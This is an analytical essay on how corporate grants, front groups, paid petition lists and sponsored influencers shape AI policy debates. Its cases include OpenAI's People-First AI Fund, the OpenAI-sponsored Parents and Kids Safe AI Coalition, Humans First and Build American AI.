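When an agency issues a final rule, it also publishes a discussion of the comments it received. Bertrand and colleagues compared companies that had commented on the same rule. They found that the agency's discussion was more similar to a company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation, when one of the company's recent grantees had also commented. Agencies that regularly name commenters also cited these companies about 33% more often in the discussion. When the economists included agencies that seldom name anyone, the citation estimates became much smaller and some were no longer statistically significant.

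The economists compared comment letters with the discussion of the rule and left out its legal text, whose meaning can depend on a single word and which looks nothing like a comment letter. Their measure is therefore closer to how much attention a company's views received than to whether the company got the rule it wanted. The results held up when they accounted for what each company spent on lobbying the same agency, but the spending figures were rough, and a company that has allies commenting on a rule is probably also trying to influence it in ways that leave no record.

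### Bought comments and subsidized comments

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for these findings. In the "comments-for-sale" explanation, nonprofits change their comments to get money. In the "facilitation" explanation, a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it and pays for the staff time they need to say so. The statistics can't rule out either one. The economists doubt that companies could so often time their gifts to moments when nonprofits already agreed with them, but the weak wording results make that doubt less convincing.

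Facilitation does not make a nonprofit dishonest, but it can still mislead officials, because they hear more from the nonprofits that companies like and do not know why. If ten groups hold a view and ten reject it, a company might pay five of the first ten to write in. An official who receives five letters for the view and none against it will misjudge where nonprofits stand, even though no one has lied to her.

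The evidence that grants can buy an organization's position outright comes from particular episodes, some of which are hard to explain any other way. The Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014, as donations doubled, it filed comments with the state's utility regulator that copied the company's lobbying materials word for word. The regulator cited those comments when it cut its energy-saving goals by 90%. The conference's director later acknowledged that the money had depended on supporting the utilities. In Cleveland, members of a Baptist congregation had marched against an electricity company's plan. After the company's foundation began giving the church $100,000 grants in 2016, the church's leader was the lead signatory of a letter to the governor supporting the plan.

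Several of the utility cases come from a report by the Energy and Policy Institute, which, as Chicago Booth noted, gets funding from charities that support conservation and climate action. The institute's interest doesn't make the documents false, but people who collect such cases are looking for the worst ones. The cases therefore show that companies sometimes buy positions, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

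The Florida case also shows why this matters for representative standing. Black households in Florida pay electricity bills, and a civil rights group might have good reasons to take either side on energy-saving goals. The regulator could treat the group's comments as the view of those households, even though the text was the utility's own.

### How much company giving is political

An earlier paper by four of the same economists, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), used changes in congressional committee membership to study donors' motives. When a member of Congress joins a committee that handles issues on which a company lobbies, the member becomes more useful to the company, but the needs of the member's district stay the same. If the company's foundation then gives more to charities in that district, politics is a likely reason.

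The economists found this pattern, and they also found that company foundations gave less to charities in a district for a while after its member left Congress, presumably because the successor had less seniority. A nonprofit with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive company foundation money as a similar nonprofit without one.

To estimate how much giving was political, the economists compared it with donations from companies' political action committees, or PACs, which they assumed were entirely political. When the number of issues a company and a member shared rose by 1%, PAC donations rose by 0.637% and charitable gifts by 0.040%. If all charitable giving were political, it should respond about as strongly as PAC donations. It responded 6.3% as strongly (0.040/0.637), so they inferred that 6.3% of it was political. US companies gave $18 billion to charity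 in 2014, so the political share would be $1.13 billion, which is 2.5 times what company PACs gave candidates in a year and about 35% of spending on federal lobbying.

The 6.3% estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Other versions of the calculation gave up to 15.9%, and the estimate doubles to 12.6% if a committee seat increases the usefulness of PAC money twice as much as that of charitable gifts. The dollar figure also assumes that other American companies give the way large company foundations do. On any of these figures, most company giving is not political in this sense, so a company grant alone is weak evidence of a political purpose. The paper is also about pleasing politicians, and a grant that makes a member of Congress look good at home need not change anything the charity says.

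Both papers leave out money that companies give directly rather than through a foundation. Bertrand told Blei that, because of this gap, the results "might just be the tip of the iceberg." Bombardini said on an American Economic Association podcast that the tax agency has the data on direct gifts but researchers can't see them.

### OpenAI's fund for community groups

AI companies and the foundations tied to them now make large, openly declared grants to groups that long predate lobbying about chatbots. OpenAI runs the largest of the widely noticed grant programs for community groups. In July 2025 the company promised $50 million to nonprofits, a decision that OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* attributes to advice gathered by a commission the company had set up. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that nearly 3,000 organizations applied and that in December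 2025 the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 of them, an average of about $195,000. The foundation later gave the remaining $9.5 million, much of it for health projects, and promised another $50 million for 2026.

Groups could spend the first grants however they chose. Associated Press (2025) reported that the recipients included dance companies, journalism organizations and community groups, and that few worked on technology. Most had probably never taken a position on AI law, so there would be little to compare in their statements before and after the grants.

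Selection is easier to see, because the OpenAI Foundation published its criteria for 2026. *Committing to communities* requires applicants to show "a genuine interest in exploring how AI can strengthen their work". They don't have to use OpenAI's products, and groups that help people make informed decisions about AI tools can qualify. Think tanks and university centers housed within larger institutions are ineligible. A legal aid office that has concluded AI tools harm its clients could apply, but would have trouble writing a competitive application. Over several years, rules like these could produce hundreds of funded groups that sincerely speak well of AI.

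The 2026 rules require most applicants to have an annual budget between $500,000 and $10 million. A grant of $195,000 would be 39% of the smallest eligible budget and 2% of the largest. The smallest groups would therefore find it hardest to do without a renewal, and they may also be the closest to the people they serve.

Grantees can later become involved in a field where they have no history. Bertrand and colleagues recount that when AT&T tried to buy its rival T-Mobile, recipients of AT&T Foundation money, including a homeless shelter in Louisiana and the Gay & Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation (GLAAD), wrote to the federal regulator in support. The shelter had received its donation five months before the companies announced the deal. None of the groups mentioned the money in their letters. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the press reported its endorsement and funding.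 The published terms of OpenAI's fund include no request for favors of this kind. It would be sensible to check whether its grantees begin to appear at hearings on AI bills, and whether they mention the grant when they do.

One of the later grants went to the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which will work with Axios Media and others to train local reporters to use AI. Axios is also a main source of news about AI money in politics, including money from OpenAI's president. The tie is modest and openly declared, and in October 2026 Axios published *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026), an exclusive about a campaign against politicians the industry supports. Readers weighing its coverage should still know about the tie.

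Other funders have complained that the grants are too small. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first round was "embarrassingly small" for a foundation whose stake in OpenAI is worth roughly $130 billion on paper.

### A union that took the money and kept criticizing

In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to finance a $23 million academy with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union, to train teachers in AI. Judging by its public record, the AFT has not become quieter about the industry since then, which suggests that company money does not reliably soften what recipients say.

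The AFT has backed Guardrails Alliance, which Constantin (2026) describes as a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions, set up to counter more than $100 million from Silicon Valley. In September 2026 the union's president, Randi Weingarten, asked the Treasury secretary to investigate whether the AI sector's borrowing endangers members' pensions (AFT, 2026). Five days later, the union's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026) called on officials to treat safety as seriously as innovation.

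The AFT was never likely to depend on this grant, because $23 million is a one-time sum of about $12 for each of its 1.875 million members. Its elected officers would also have to answer to teachers if the union went easy on its funders. The AFT's example is reassuring about large membership organizations, but it tells us little about a charity with a staff of six.

Criticizing an industry is also easier than criticizing a particular donor. In the same month as the letter to the Treasury, the AFT (2026) announced a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard" for schools, which it and its New York affiliate had negotiated with Microsoft over several months. The union says the standard creates legally enforceable protections. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objected that the union had signed it with a company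 that funds the union's academy. The site belongs to a Trotskyist political organization that opposes union leaderships in general, so it would probably have attacked any deal. But it is right that Microsoft was paying for the union's training program while negotiating with it, and outsiders can't tell whether the union would have demanded more from a company that paid it nothing. It would be useful to compare these terms with terms Microsoft agreed to with a teachers' union that had no company money.

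The grant may also have affected which issues the union raises more than its opinions on them. Running an academy that teaches hundreds of thousands of teachers to use AI makes it harder for the union to argue later that AI doesn't belong in classrooms, and the companies gain future customers whatever Weingarten writes to the Treasury. Selection matters here too, because a union that wanted AI out of schools would not have been offered the academy or would have refused it.

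### Testing AI money properly

*Hall of Mirrors* covers foundation grants to charities through 2016. Its results give a reason to look for influence in AI companies' giving, but they don't show how much there is. Announcements and news reports about the OpenAI fund and the teachers' academy don't show this either, because they record who received money and what some recipients said afterward, but not what those recipients would have said without the money.

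A researcher could use OpenAI's fund to test whether grants change what organizations say. The fund turned down more than 2,700 applicants, and some must have come close to getting a grant. If the foundation released its rankings, the researcher could compare groups just above the cutoff with groups just below it. The two sets should be much alike except for the money, so if the funded groups later wrote more warmly about AI or signed fewer letters supporting regulation, the grant would be the likely cause. The same method could test the effect of academic grants. The study would have to follow groups' statements for several years, since a group may not face a hard choice about what to say until its grant comes up for renewal.

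### Silence

*Hall of Mirrors* compares the wording of comments only when both the company and the nonprofit commented. This comparison would leave out a nonprofit that took a grant and then decided not to submit a critical comment, so it could miss the most valuable thing a donor gets, which is the nonprofit's silence.

An organization's silence on an issue is hard to notice unless it has campaigned on that issue before. Save the Children had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in five places, including Philadelphia and Washington state. Bertrand and colleagues report that it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009 and stopped campaigning for the taxes in 2010. The timing suggests that the money may have influenced the decision, though a charity can also drop a campaign because it is losing or because its priorities have changed.

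Donors can also discourage criticism by cutting off groups that speak up. The NAACP's branch in St. Louis lost its usual grant from Peabody Coal after it criticized coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch president asked about the money, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Philip Morris stopped funding the Young Women's Christian Association after the association signed a public letter against tobacco marketing. The grants hadn't kept either group silent, but the director of another group with the same donor could conclude that criticism would put her own funding at risk. If she then chose not to sign a letter, it would look as though she had just been too busy.

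A group that hopes for a grant has the same reason to be careful about what it says as a group that has one, and there are usually many more hopeful groups than funded ones. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of dozens of foundations and nonprofits in California, had asked the state's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI was using charitable assets for private profit. OpenAI's fund opened in September 2025, a month before the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the company's restructuring. Any California nonprofit applying to the fund at the time had a reason not to join the coalition, whether or not OpenAI intended this, and almost all the applicants received nothing. No evidence shows that any of them held back, though it is hard to imagine what could show this other than a director saying so.

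Researchers can still look for gaps in a group's public statements. Coalitions publish their letters with the signers' names, so researchers can check whether a group that signed the last four letters on AI in schools is missing from the fifth, and whether it received a grant in between. Former staff can describe drafts that the group never released. It is also worth asking the group directly, since a director who has turned down or lost funding will often be glad to talk about it.

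## How a front group is set up

Besides giving grants to existing organizations, a sponsor can create a new one, name it after the people whose support it wants, and ask other groups to let it use their names.

The sponsor first has lawyers register a nonprofit, a company or a political committee. The new group has its own name and address, so emails and advertisements can come from it instead of the sponsor. Its name usually refers to a constituency, such as parents or small businesses, and seldom to the industry that funds it. The sponsor then hires a public affairs firm, which builds a website and writes to organizations that the intended audience already trusts. The firm asks them for something small, often to endorse a few principles that hardly anyone opposes. Once enough organizations agree, the group publishes their names as a coalition and shows the list to lawmakers and reporters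 as evidence of a movement.

Honest coalitions do most of these things too. Twenty hospitals that want a law on nurse staffing may well register a group, hire a firm and publish a list of members. Asking endorsers to agree only to principles is more of a problem in a front group, because a sponsor they may not know about decides which bill those principles support. The principle "Chatbots should not harm children" can be used to support a bill that lets parents sue AI companies or a bill that stops parents from suing.

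Technology companies used these methods before chatbots became a political issue. Facebook was a founding funder of the American Edge Project, which campaigned in the name of American innovation against new antitrust rules for technology companies. The Connected Commerce Council, which Google and Amazon supported, opposed similar rules and said it spoke for small businesses. When reporters contacted businesses on its membership list in 2022, some said they had never heard of the council.

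### A ballot measure with two sponsors

In 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, co-sponsored a California bill to restrict children's use of AI chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. Jim Steyer, who founded Common Sense Media, then filed a ballot initiative, and OpenAI filed a competing one. On January 9, 2026, the two organizations dropped both measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

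Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the merged text. The measure would have required AI companies to use age assurance (technology that estimates or verifies a user's age), banned advertising aimed at children and prevented chatbots from engaging children in simulated romance. It also provided for annual independent audits and enforcement by the state's attorney general, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

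Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust mattered for OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate". Steyer cited polls in which large majorities of Californians wanted stronger protections, and said he would use whatever strategy got them into law. His reasoning is understandable, since a group that has just lost to a company's lobbyists can gain from a measure that the company will pay for. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI pledged $10 million to the measure.

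Up to this point anyone who followed the news could see who was involved.

### Where OpenAI's name appeared

The day before the joint announcement, three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The San Francisco Standard reported this on April 1, and *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) retells its findings at length. Zukas writes for Mysterium VPN, which sells a type of software people often use to get around age checks. The Standard's main backer is Michael Moritz, a former head of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, which has invested in OpenAI, so the newspaper had no obvious commercial reason to embarrass the company.

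A state filing confirms that OpenAI sponsored the coalition. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI executive, signed OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) under penalty of perjury on January 22. It gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety A", which seems to be cut off because the form ran out of room. It also lists the companies that own OpenAI's operating business, including Microsoft. In this filing, OpenAI told the state more about who backed the coalition than many advocacy groups publish about themselves.

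The people the coalition was trying to recruit saw much less.

| When (2026) | Where | What it showed about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Announcement of the ballot measure | Named in the headline, beside Common Sense Media |
| January 22 | State filing | Named as a sponsor in the committee's own title |
| February | Emails to child safety groups | Not named; the initiative was "sponsored by Common Sense" |
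| February | Flyer attached to the emails | Named in small print |
| March | New round of emails | Not named |
| From March 17 | Coalition's homepage and membership page | Not named |

The February emails correctly named Common Sense Media as a sponsor of the initiative, but naming one sponsor can mislead people more than naming none. A director who sees a familiar children's charity has no reason to look for other sponsors. To find OpenAI, she would have had to read the small print on an attachment or look up the committee in the state's campaign finance records, and few people do either before endorsing a child safety effort.

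By March the coalition's public affairs firms had stopped asking for help with a ballot measure and were instead asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety". Zukas calls the small-print notice on the February flyer legally required, but the March request omitted it. The rule may not have applied to a statement of general principles, which would explain the omission, but the coalition could still have included the notice.

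The coalition launched publicly on March 17 with 14 member organizations. At least three of them had joined without knowing about OpenAI's role. Two resigned after learning of it, and a third said it first heard of the connection when the Standard called. Some of the other eleven may have known and not minded. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but did not accuse the coalition of lying.

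Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role before joining and declined. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Golin said he didn't want OpenAI to write its own rules for how it interacts with children. The coalition could have prevented most of the complaints by saying at the top of its first email that OpenAI had founded it and was funding it. Golin's refusal suggests that some groups would then have declined to join.

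The emails also named the offices of California assembly members as collaborators. The members told the Standard that they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill, and one office did not know who belonged to it. Appearing to have lawmakers involved helps a coalition recruit nonprofits, whose membership later makes lawmakers more willing to listen.

Even people who heard OpenAI's name would not necessarily have learned its role. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* describes an NBC Bay Area report that OpenAI was "joining forces with" a group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI coalition. A viewer would reasonably have assumed that OpenAI had decided to support an existing parents' group, but OpenAI's own lawyers had created the coalition.

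### Was it a front group?

Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, looked at the coalition's website and told the Standard that the group met the "classic definition of astroturfing". The coalition was also a front group, at least at its launch, because a sponsor had created it and its public pages did not say so.

OpenAI has a partial defense against the charge of secrecy. It had announced its support for the ballot measure in January, under almost the same name as the coalition, and the committee's registered title included OpenAI's name. Some of the coverage ignored this, and "secretly" is too strong a word for a sponsorship on the public record. The headline on Wilkins's article also says OpenAI funded the nonprofits' own work, but the article describes only a coalition that OpenAI funded and that sought the nonprofits' endorsements. OpenAI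 did not make this defense to Gizmodo, which had asked for comment and received none by the time it published.

The defense does little to support a claim to speak for others, though. Regulators and reporters could learn from the state form, but the emails gave nonprofit directors no reason to look for it before they lent their groups' names.

Zukas and Gizmodo both suggest another motive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, a company whose biometric identity product can be used for age checks, and a law requiring them could bring it customers. This is a conflict of interest, but neither article shows that it shaped the campaign. The risk of a stricter bill gave OpenAI a simpler reason to support one it could accept.

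### What the critics wanted changed

The measure itself drew opposition before anyone complained about the emails. Soon after the January announcement, two groups that had sponsored California technology laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent lawmakers a letter against it. LAist, a nonprofit newsroom funded partly by audience donations, reported their objections in *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. The groups argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from consumer protections already in state law. It also covered only "severe harms", which they said left out emotional distress that a companion chatbot might cause.

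John Bennett, who directs CITED, had two further complaints. The first was that if voters passed the measure, changing it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, a high bar for rules about a fast-changing technology. The second was that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the child and consumer advocates who had been lobbying alongside his group. Common Sense Media had made concessions on an issue that many groups and millions of families cared about, without any authority to settle for them. Bennett had no such authority either, and Steyer could at least point to polls showing that voters wanted something done.

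Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or the legislature passed it. LAist noted that this did not directly address the objections. OpenAI did not comment in time for the article.

After Common Sense Media met with opponents in February, the sponsors put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the legislature. On March 17, the day of the coalition's debut, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) announced that it had joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative altogether. EPIC (2026) said the measure would limit families' ability to sue, and the signers noted that at least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT. EPIC was promoting its own model chatbot bill, so it wasn't a neutral judge. Common Sense Media had said that it wrote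 the measure's text itself, but the signers wrote to OpenAI, evidently because they thought the decision was the company's to make.

### From the ballot to Adam's Law

In September 2026, Newsom signed a California chatbot law called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes sometimes tense negotiations between OpenAI and the bill's three authors. One of them, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had written the bill that Newsom vetoed the year before. O'Leary, who had signed the coalition's filing in January, negotiated for OpenAI.

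The law includes several provisions from the ballot measure, such as age verification, parental controls and limits on advertising to children. It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including emotionally manipulative replies that encourage dependence and isolate users from friends and family. That largely addresses the objection in the CITED letter. OpenAI nevertheless told Newsom in a letter, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), that it "strongly supports" the bill.

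By then OpenAI was lobbying under its own name, and so were its rivals. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved". Anthropic avoided having to comply, on the ground that it doesn't allow users under 18. Unlike the groups that received the February emails, the lawmakers knew whose interests each negotiator represented and could discount what they heard. People can still reasonably dislike so much company influence over a child safety law.

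Fairplay also criticized the proposals OpenAI made under its own name. A week after the Standard's report, Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) dismissed them as "half-measures". Golin had objected both to OpenAI's influence over the rules and to the way it recruited support, and better disclosure would have dealt only with the recruiting.

### What Common Sense Media gave up

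Common Sense Media runs an institute that tests AI products, and the institute lists the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic among its funders. The funding alone does not show that OpenAI has captured Common Sense Media. The institute acknowledges that some funders make products it tests, and it claims complete editorial independence over the results.

In October 2026 the group put that claim to a fairly hard test when it rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after finding that the chatbot failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A group afraid of losing OpenAI's goodwill would have used gentler words or delayed the report.

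Still, a harsh rating causes a funder some embarrassment, while a concession on liability could save it a lot of money in court. The October rating is good evidence that OpenAI could not control what Common Sense Media published, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's money did not influence the January deal, though the group may simply have judged that half of what it wanted was better than another veto. The greatest harm to the group may have been to its reputation, which the coalition's emails used to reassure people who would have been warier of OpenAI.

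### The charge against Humans First

Supporters of AI regulation face a similar accusation. Humans First, the populist group that organized the letter to President Trump about testing powerful models, says it is nonpartisan and wants to put AI's future "in the hands of everyday people". It holds town halls and promotes state bills that would create an AI bill of rights. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* alleges that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated Humans First in California without publicizing their jobs at the Center, and set up a companion lobbying organization two months later. The Center is a San Francisco nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

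The Dossier opposes Humans First, which it calls "a censorship vehicle". It treats almost any AI safety standard as a plan to control speech, but offers little evidence for this. Its claim about the founders is specific, though, and readers can check it against California's public corporate filings. The article doesn't quote from those filings, so the claim remains an allegation by a hostile source until someone checks them. If it is correct, the connection is closer than the word "employees" suggests, because Zhang co-founded the Center for AI Safety.

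Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, is the best-known conservative at Humans First. The Dossier says that the group first presented him as a co-founder and later as a senior fellow. Two versions of a report by The Verge differ in the same way. *Pro human ai declaration fli*, thevergetoday's reproduction of the report, calls Allen a senior fellow, while a rewrite by AIChief calls him a co-founder. The difference fits a change of title, but a careless rewrite could also explain it. It is also unclear what a change would prove. Safety researchers did not create the group alone if Allen really helped found it, but the charge against the group is stronger if his title was for show.

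The Verge also reported that Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invited Allen to a meeting in New Orleans that led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The Dossier treats this as part of the same operation, but the Institute and the Center for AI Safety are separate organizations. They share many concerns, and the article links both to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose donors fund much AI safety work. Shared ideas and even shared donors don't show that one group controls another. The Institute also did not hide its part in the declaration. It announced the signatories in a press release on its website, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), although the list of people at the meeting stayed private.

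The funding is less clear than The Dossier's subtitle, "Funded by pro-censorship billionaires", suggests. The article reports that the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, but it names no sum that either organization gave to Humans First. It also weakens its claim that "all of it is astroturf" by conceding that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may sincerely distrust AI, and by saying that the organizers "harvested" views they had not created. Finding people who already agree with you and helping them organize is ordinary politics, and most unions and churches do it.

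### Control, disclosure and participation

OpenAI almost certainly controls its coalition. Its lawyers formed the committee, its executive signed the papers, and as of April 2026 it was the only funder. The evidence that the Center for AI Safety controls Humans First is much weaker. People can start a nonprofit without acting for their employer, just as Greg Brockman can give to Leading the Future without OpenAI giving. To show control, a critic would need to know who sits on the board of Humans First, who pays most of its budget, and whether the Center could replace or overrule its leaders. Humans First could settle much of the question by publishing this information.

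Humans First might have disclosed less than the coalition did. Anyone who found the coalition's state filing would have seen OpenAI's name in the title. If The Dossier is right, the incorporation papers of Humans First name two people but not their employers, and the group's website doesn't mention either person. Conservatives who join a populist movement against Silicon Valley might well want to know that San Francisco safety researchers started it. Some would join anyway, as some child safety groups might have joined OpenAI.

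The Center for AI Safety has been open about its role elsewhere. On Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, led by popular video creators, the Center's name appears beside the sign-up form, and signers are told that it will deliver their signatures to lawmakers. People who distrust the Center can therefore decide not to sign.

Neither group has shown much participation by the people it is named after. The coalition had organizations as members, some of which left, and there is no sign that parents chose its principles or could have changed them. Humans First has drawn real allies, including the more than 60 people who signed its letter to Trump and presumably knew what it asked for. But allies such as former presidential advisers are not everyday people. Its town halls could be better evidence of participation, depending on how many people came, who invited them, and whether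 anything they said changed what the group later asked for.

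## How visible public support is bought

A group that wants to show public support needs visible signs of it, such as a long list of names, posts by people with large followings, or letters to legislators, all of which sponsors can pay for.

### Half a million names

When Build American AI announced its 500,000 "grassroots advocates" in February 2026, it did not say how much it had spent to recruit them. Transformer estimated the spending from Google and Meta's advertising data. By the beginning of March, the group's sign-up advertisements had drawn 10 to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000, or $1.00 to $1.20 per advocate.

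The figure is rough because it leaves out staff costs, and some people may have signed up without seeing an advertisement. Transformer concludes that the advertisements appear to be the main source of the list, but only the group knows where each name came from. Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future addressed Transformer's questions about the campaign.

At $1.20 a name, the length of the list mostly reflects the group's budget. Axios reported in August 2026 that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash. That would pay for more than 41 million names at the same price, although the price would rise once the most willing people had signed up.

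The advertisements gave people different impressions of the group's aims. Some asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China". One said "Congress must act now", which someone who wants strict regulation could support. Yet the letter that the group's website provides for supporters to send asks legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Other advertisements did say that the group opposed state-by-state rules, so some people who signed up knew roughly what they were joining. Brad Carson of Public First Action called the list "vaporware", a word for products that a company announces but never delivers. That is an exaggeration, since Transformer thinks many of the names belong to real people.

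A list of weakly committed people can still be useful. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created a nonprofit called Stand With Crypto, which graded candidates on crypto policy and set up local chapters whose members sometimes wrote to or called Congress. Transformer judged that few of them became effective organizers, but the group let the industry talk about "crypto voters" instead of the wishes of a few executives. A vice president of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, ran Stand With Crypto, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. The firm's co-founder Zac Moffatt is one of Leading the Future's two heads, and Build American AI has a candidate questionnaire similar to Stand With Crypto's. If Build American AI follows the crypto model, some people on its list will do something for the cause. The group could show this by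 publishing how many have written to a legislator or come to a meeting.

The same test applies to the pro-regulation side's petitions, including the one that Americans for Responsible Innovation called a "grassroots effort". Advertising data could show whether its organizers paid to find signers, and at what price. One advantage of a petition over a mailing list is that people can read the demand before they sign.

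### Paying people whom audiences trust

Political campaigns were paying influencers before AI became an election issue. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that the company Influenceable recruited young conservatives to promote films and political campaigns without disclosing the business relationship. About a dozen of them met in Fort Worth that June and afterward posted in support of Texas's impeached attorney general, Ken Paxton.

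In 2026 the marketing agency SM4 offered paid influencer work to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers that industry. She reported in Wired that agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI is a threat. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reproduces parts of her article. A sample script began, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". Viewers who saw a mother say this would think she was sharing something she had come across, but the sponsor had supplied even the claim that she had just learned it.

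Lorenz had her own invitation, a briefing document from Build American AI, and confirmation from other creators who had received similar offers. According to the briefing document, the group wanted to expand from "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" creators to left-leaning political commentators, business and technology leaders, and men. The offer and the message are therefore well documented, but how many people accepted and the total cost are not.

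Two parenting influencers, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, labeled their videos as advertisements but did not name the sponsor. The Tech Oversight Project calls such posts "undisclosed" advertising, though in these videos only the sponsor was undisclosed. The two women did not respond to Wired. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, the company told Wired that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no funding or other support.

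A much larger operation came to light in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* connected more than 80 influencers on X to at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, appears to have organized the campaigns. When readers clicked an influencer's shortened link, their browsers usually passed briefly through mycreator.studio before reaching the article. That address included a code for the influencer and the campaign, so the firm could count the clicks or sign-ups each influencer produced.

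The evidence that the address belongs to Urban Legend is strong. Many of its links lead to pages whose addresses include "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and a creator who had confirmed to Wired that they worked for the firm used links that passed through the same address. Under an archived copy of the firm's terms from December 2023, creators earn fees for "Conversions", meaning clicks or other actions by readers, so a post that nobody clicked would earn nothing. Payment for any single post is an inference, but a good one, because someone who posts a tracked link presumably hopes to earn from it.

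Model Republic found much less about who the clients were. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Several campaigns helped Nvidia, which sells the chips, but a company can benefit from a campaign without paying for it. Many of the promoted articles attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic for being "woke", so OpenAI's allies probably didn't pay for all of them. Jordan Schachtel wrote some of the articles. He advises Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to President Trump's adviser David Sacks, and runs The Dossier, the publication that accused Humans First of astroturfing. Urban Legend declined to comment.

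A skeptical reader who clicked a link to check a claim might have reached more paid writing. The site Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted articles as sponsored. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as articles, ran a piece with no byline that praised Nvidia's sales to China. Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours of publication. Neither Trending Politics nor Upward News responded to Model Republic.

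Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes the AI industry, so it takes a side in this dispute. It published the data behind the investigation, which lets others check the work. A reader commented under another of its articles that it should disclose its own funding sources, which is a fair request of an outlet that investigates other people's money.

### Influencers who warn about AI

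Groups that warn about AI pay influencers too. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that received 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Another paid collaboration received 1.6 million. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total, so, like Build American AI, it was paying to reach other people's audiences.

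The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety. It planned to spend $100,000 a month, enough for 20 of the $5,000 TikTok videos. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of the content they made in that time to be about AI's effects on society.

The fellowship's rule specified a subject but not an opinion, so a video about AI at work would count. That gives creators more freedom than a script does. But a fellow's followers would still hear much more about AI than they otherwise would have, and the advice at the Berkeley event covered how to spread the message that AI could wipe out humanity.

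Hank Green, the best-known presenter involved, said that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views on AI, and that he leans toward thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill us. ControlAI's money evidently didn't buy his agreement, though a creator with a smaller audience might find it harder to disagree publicly with a sponsor.

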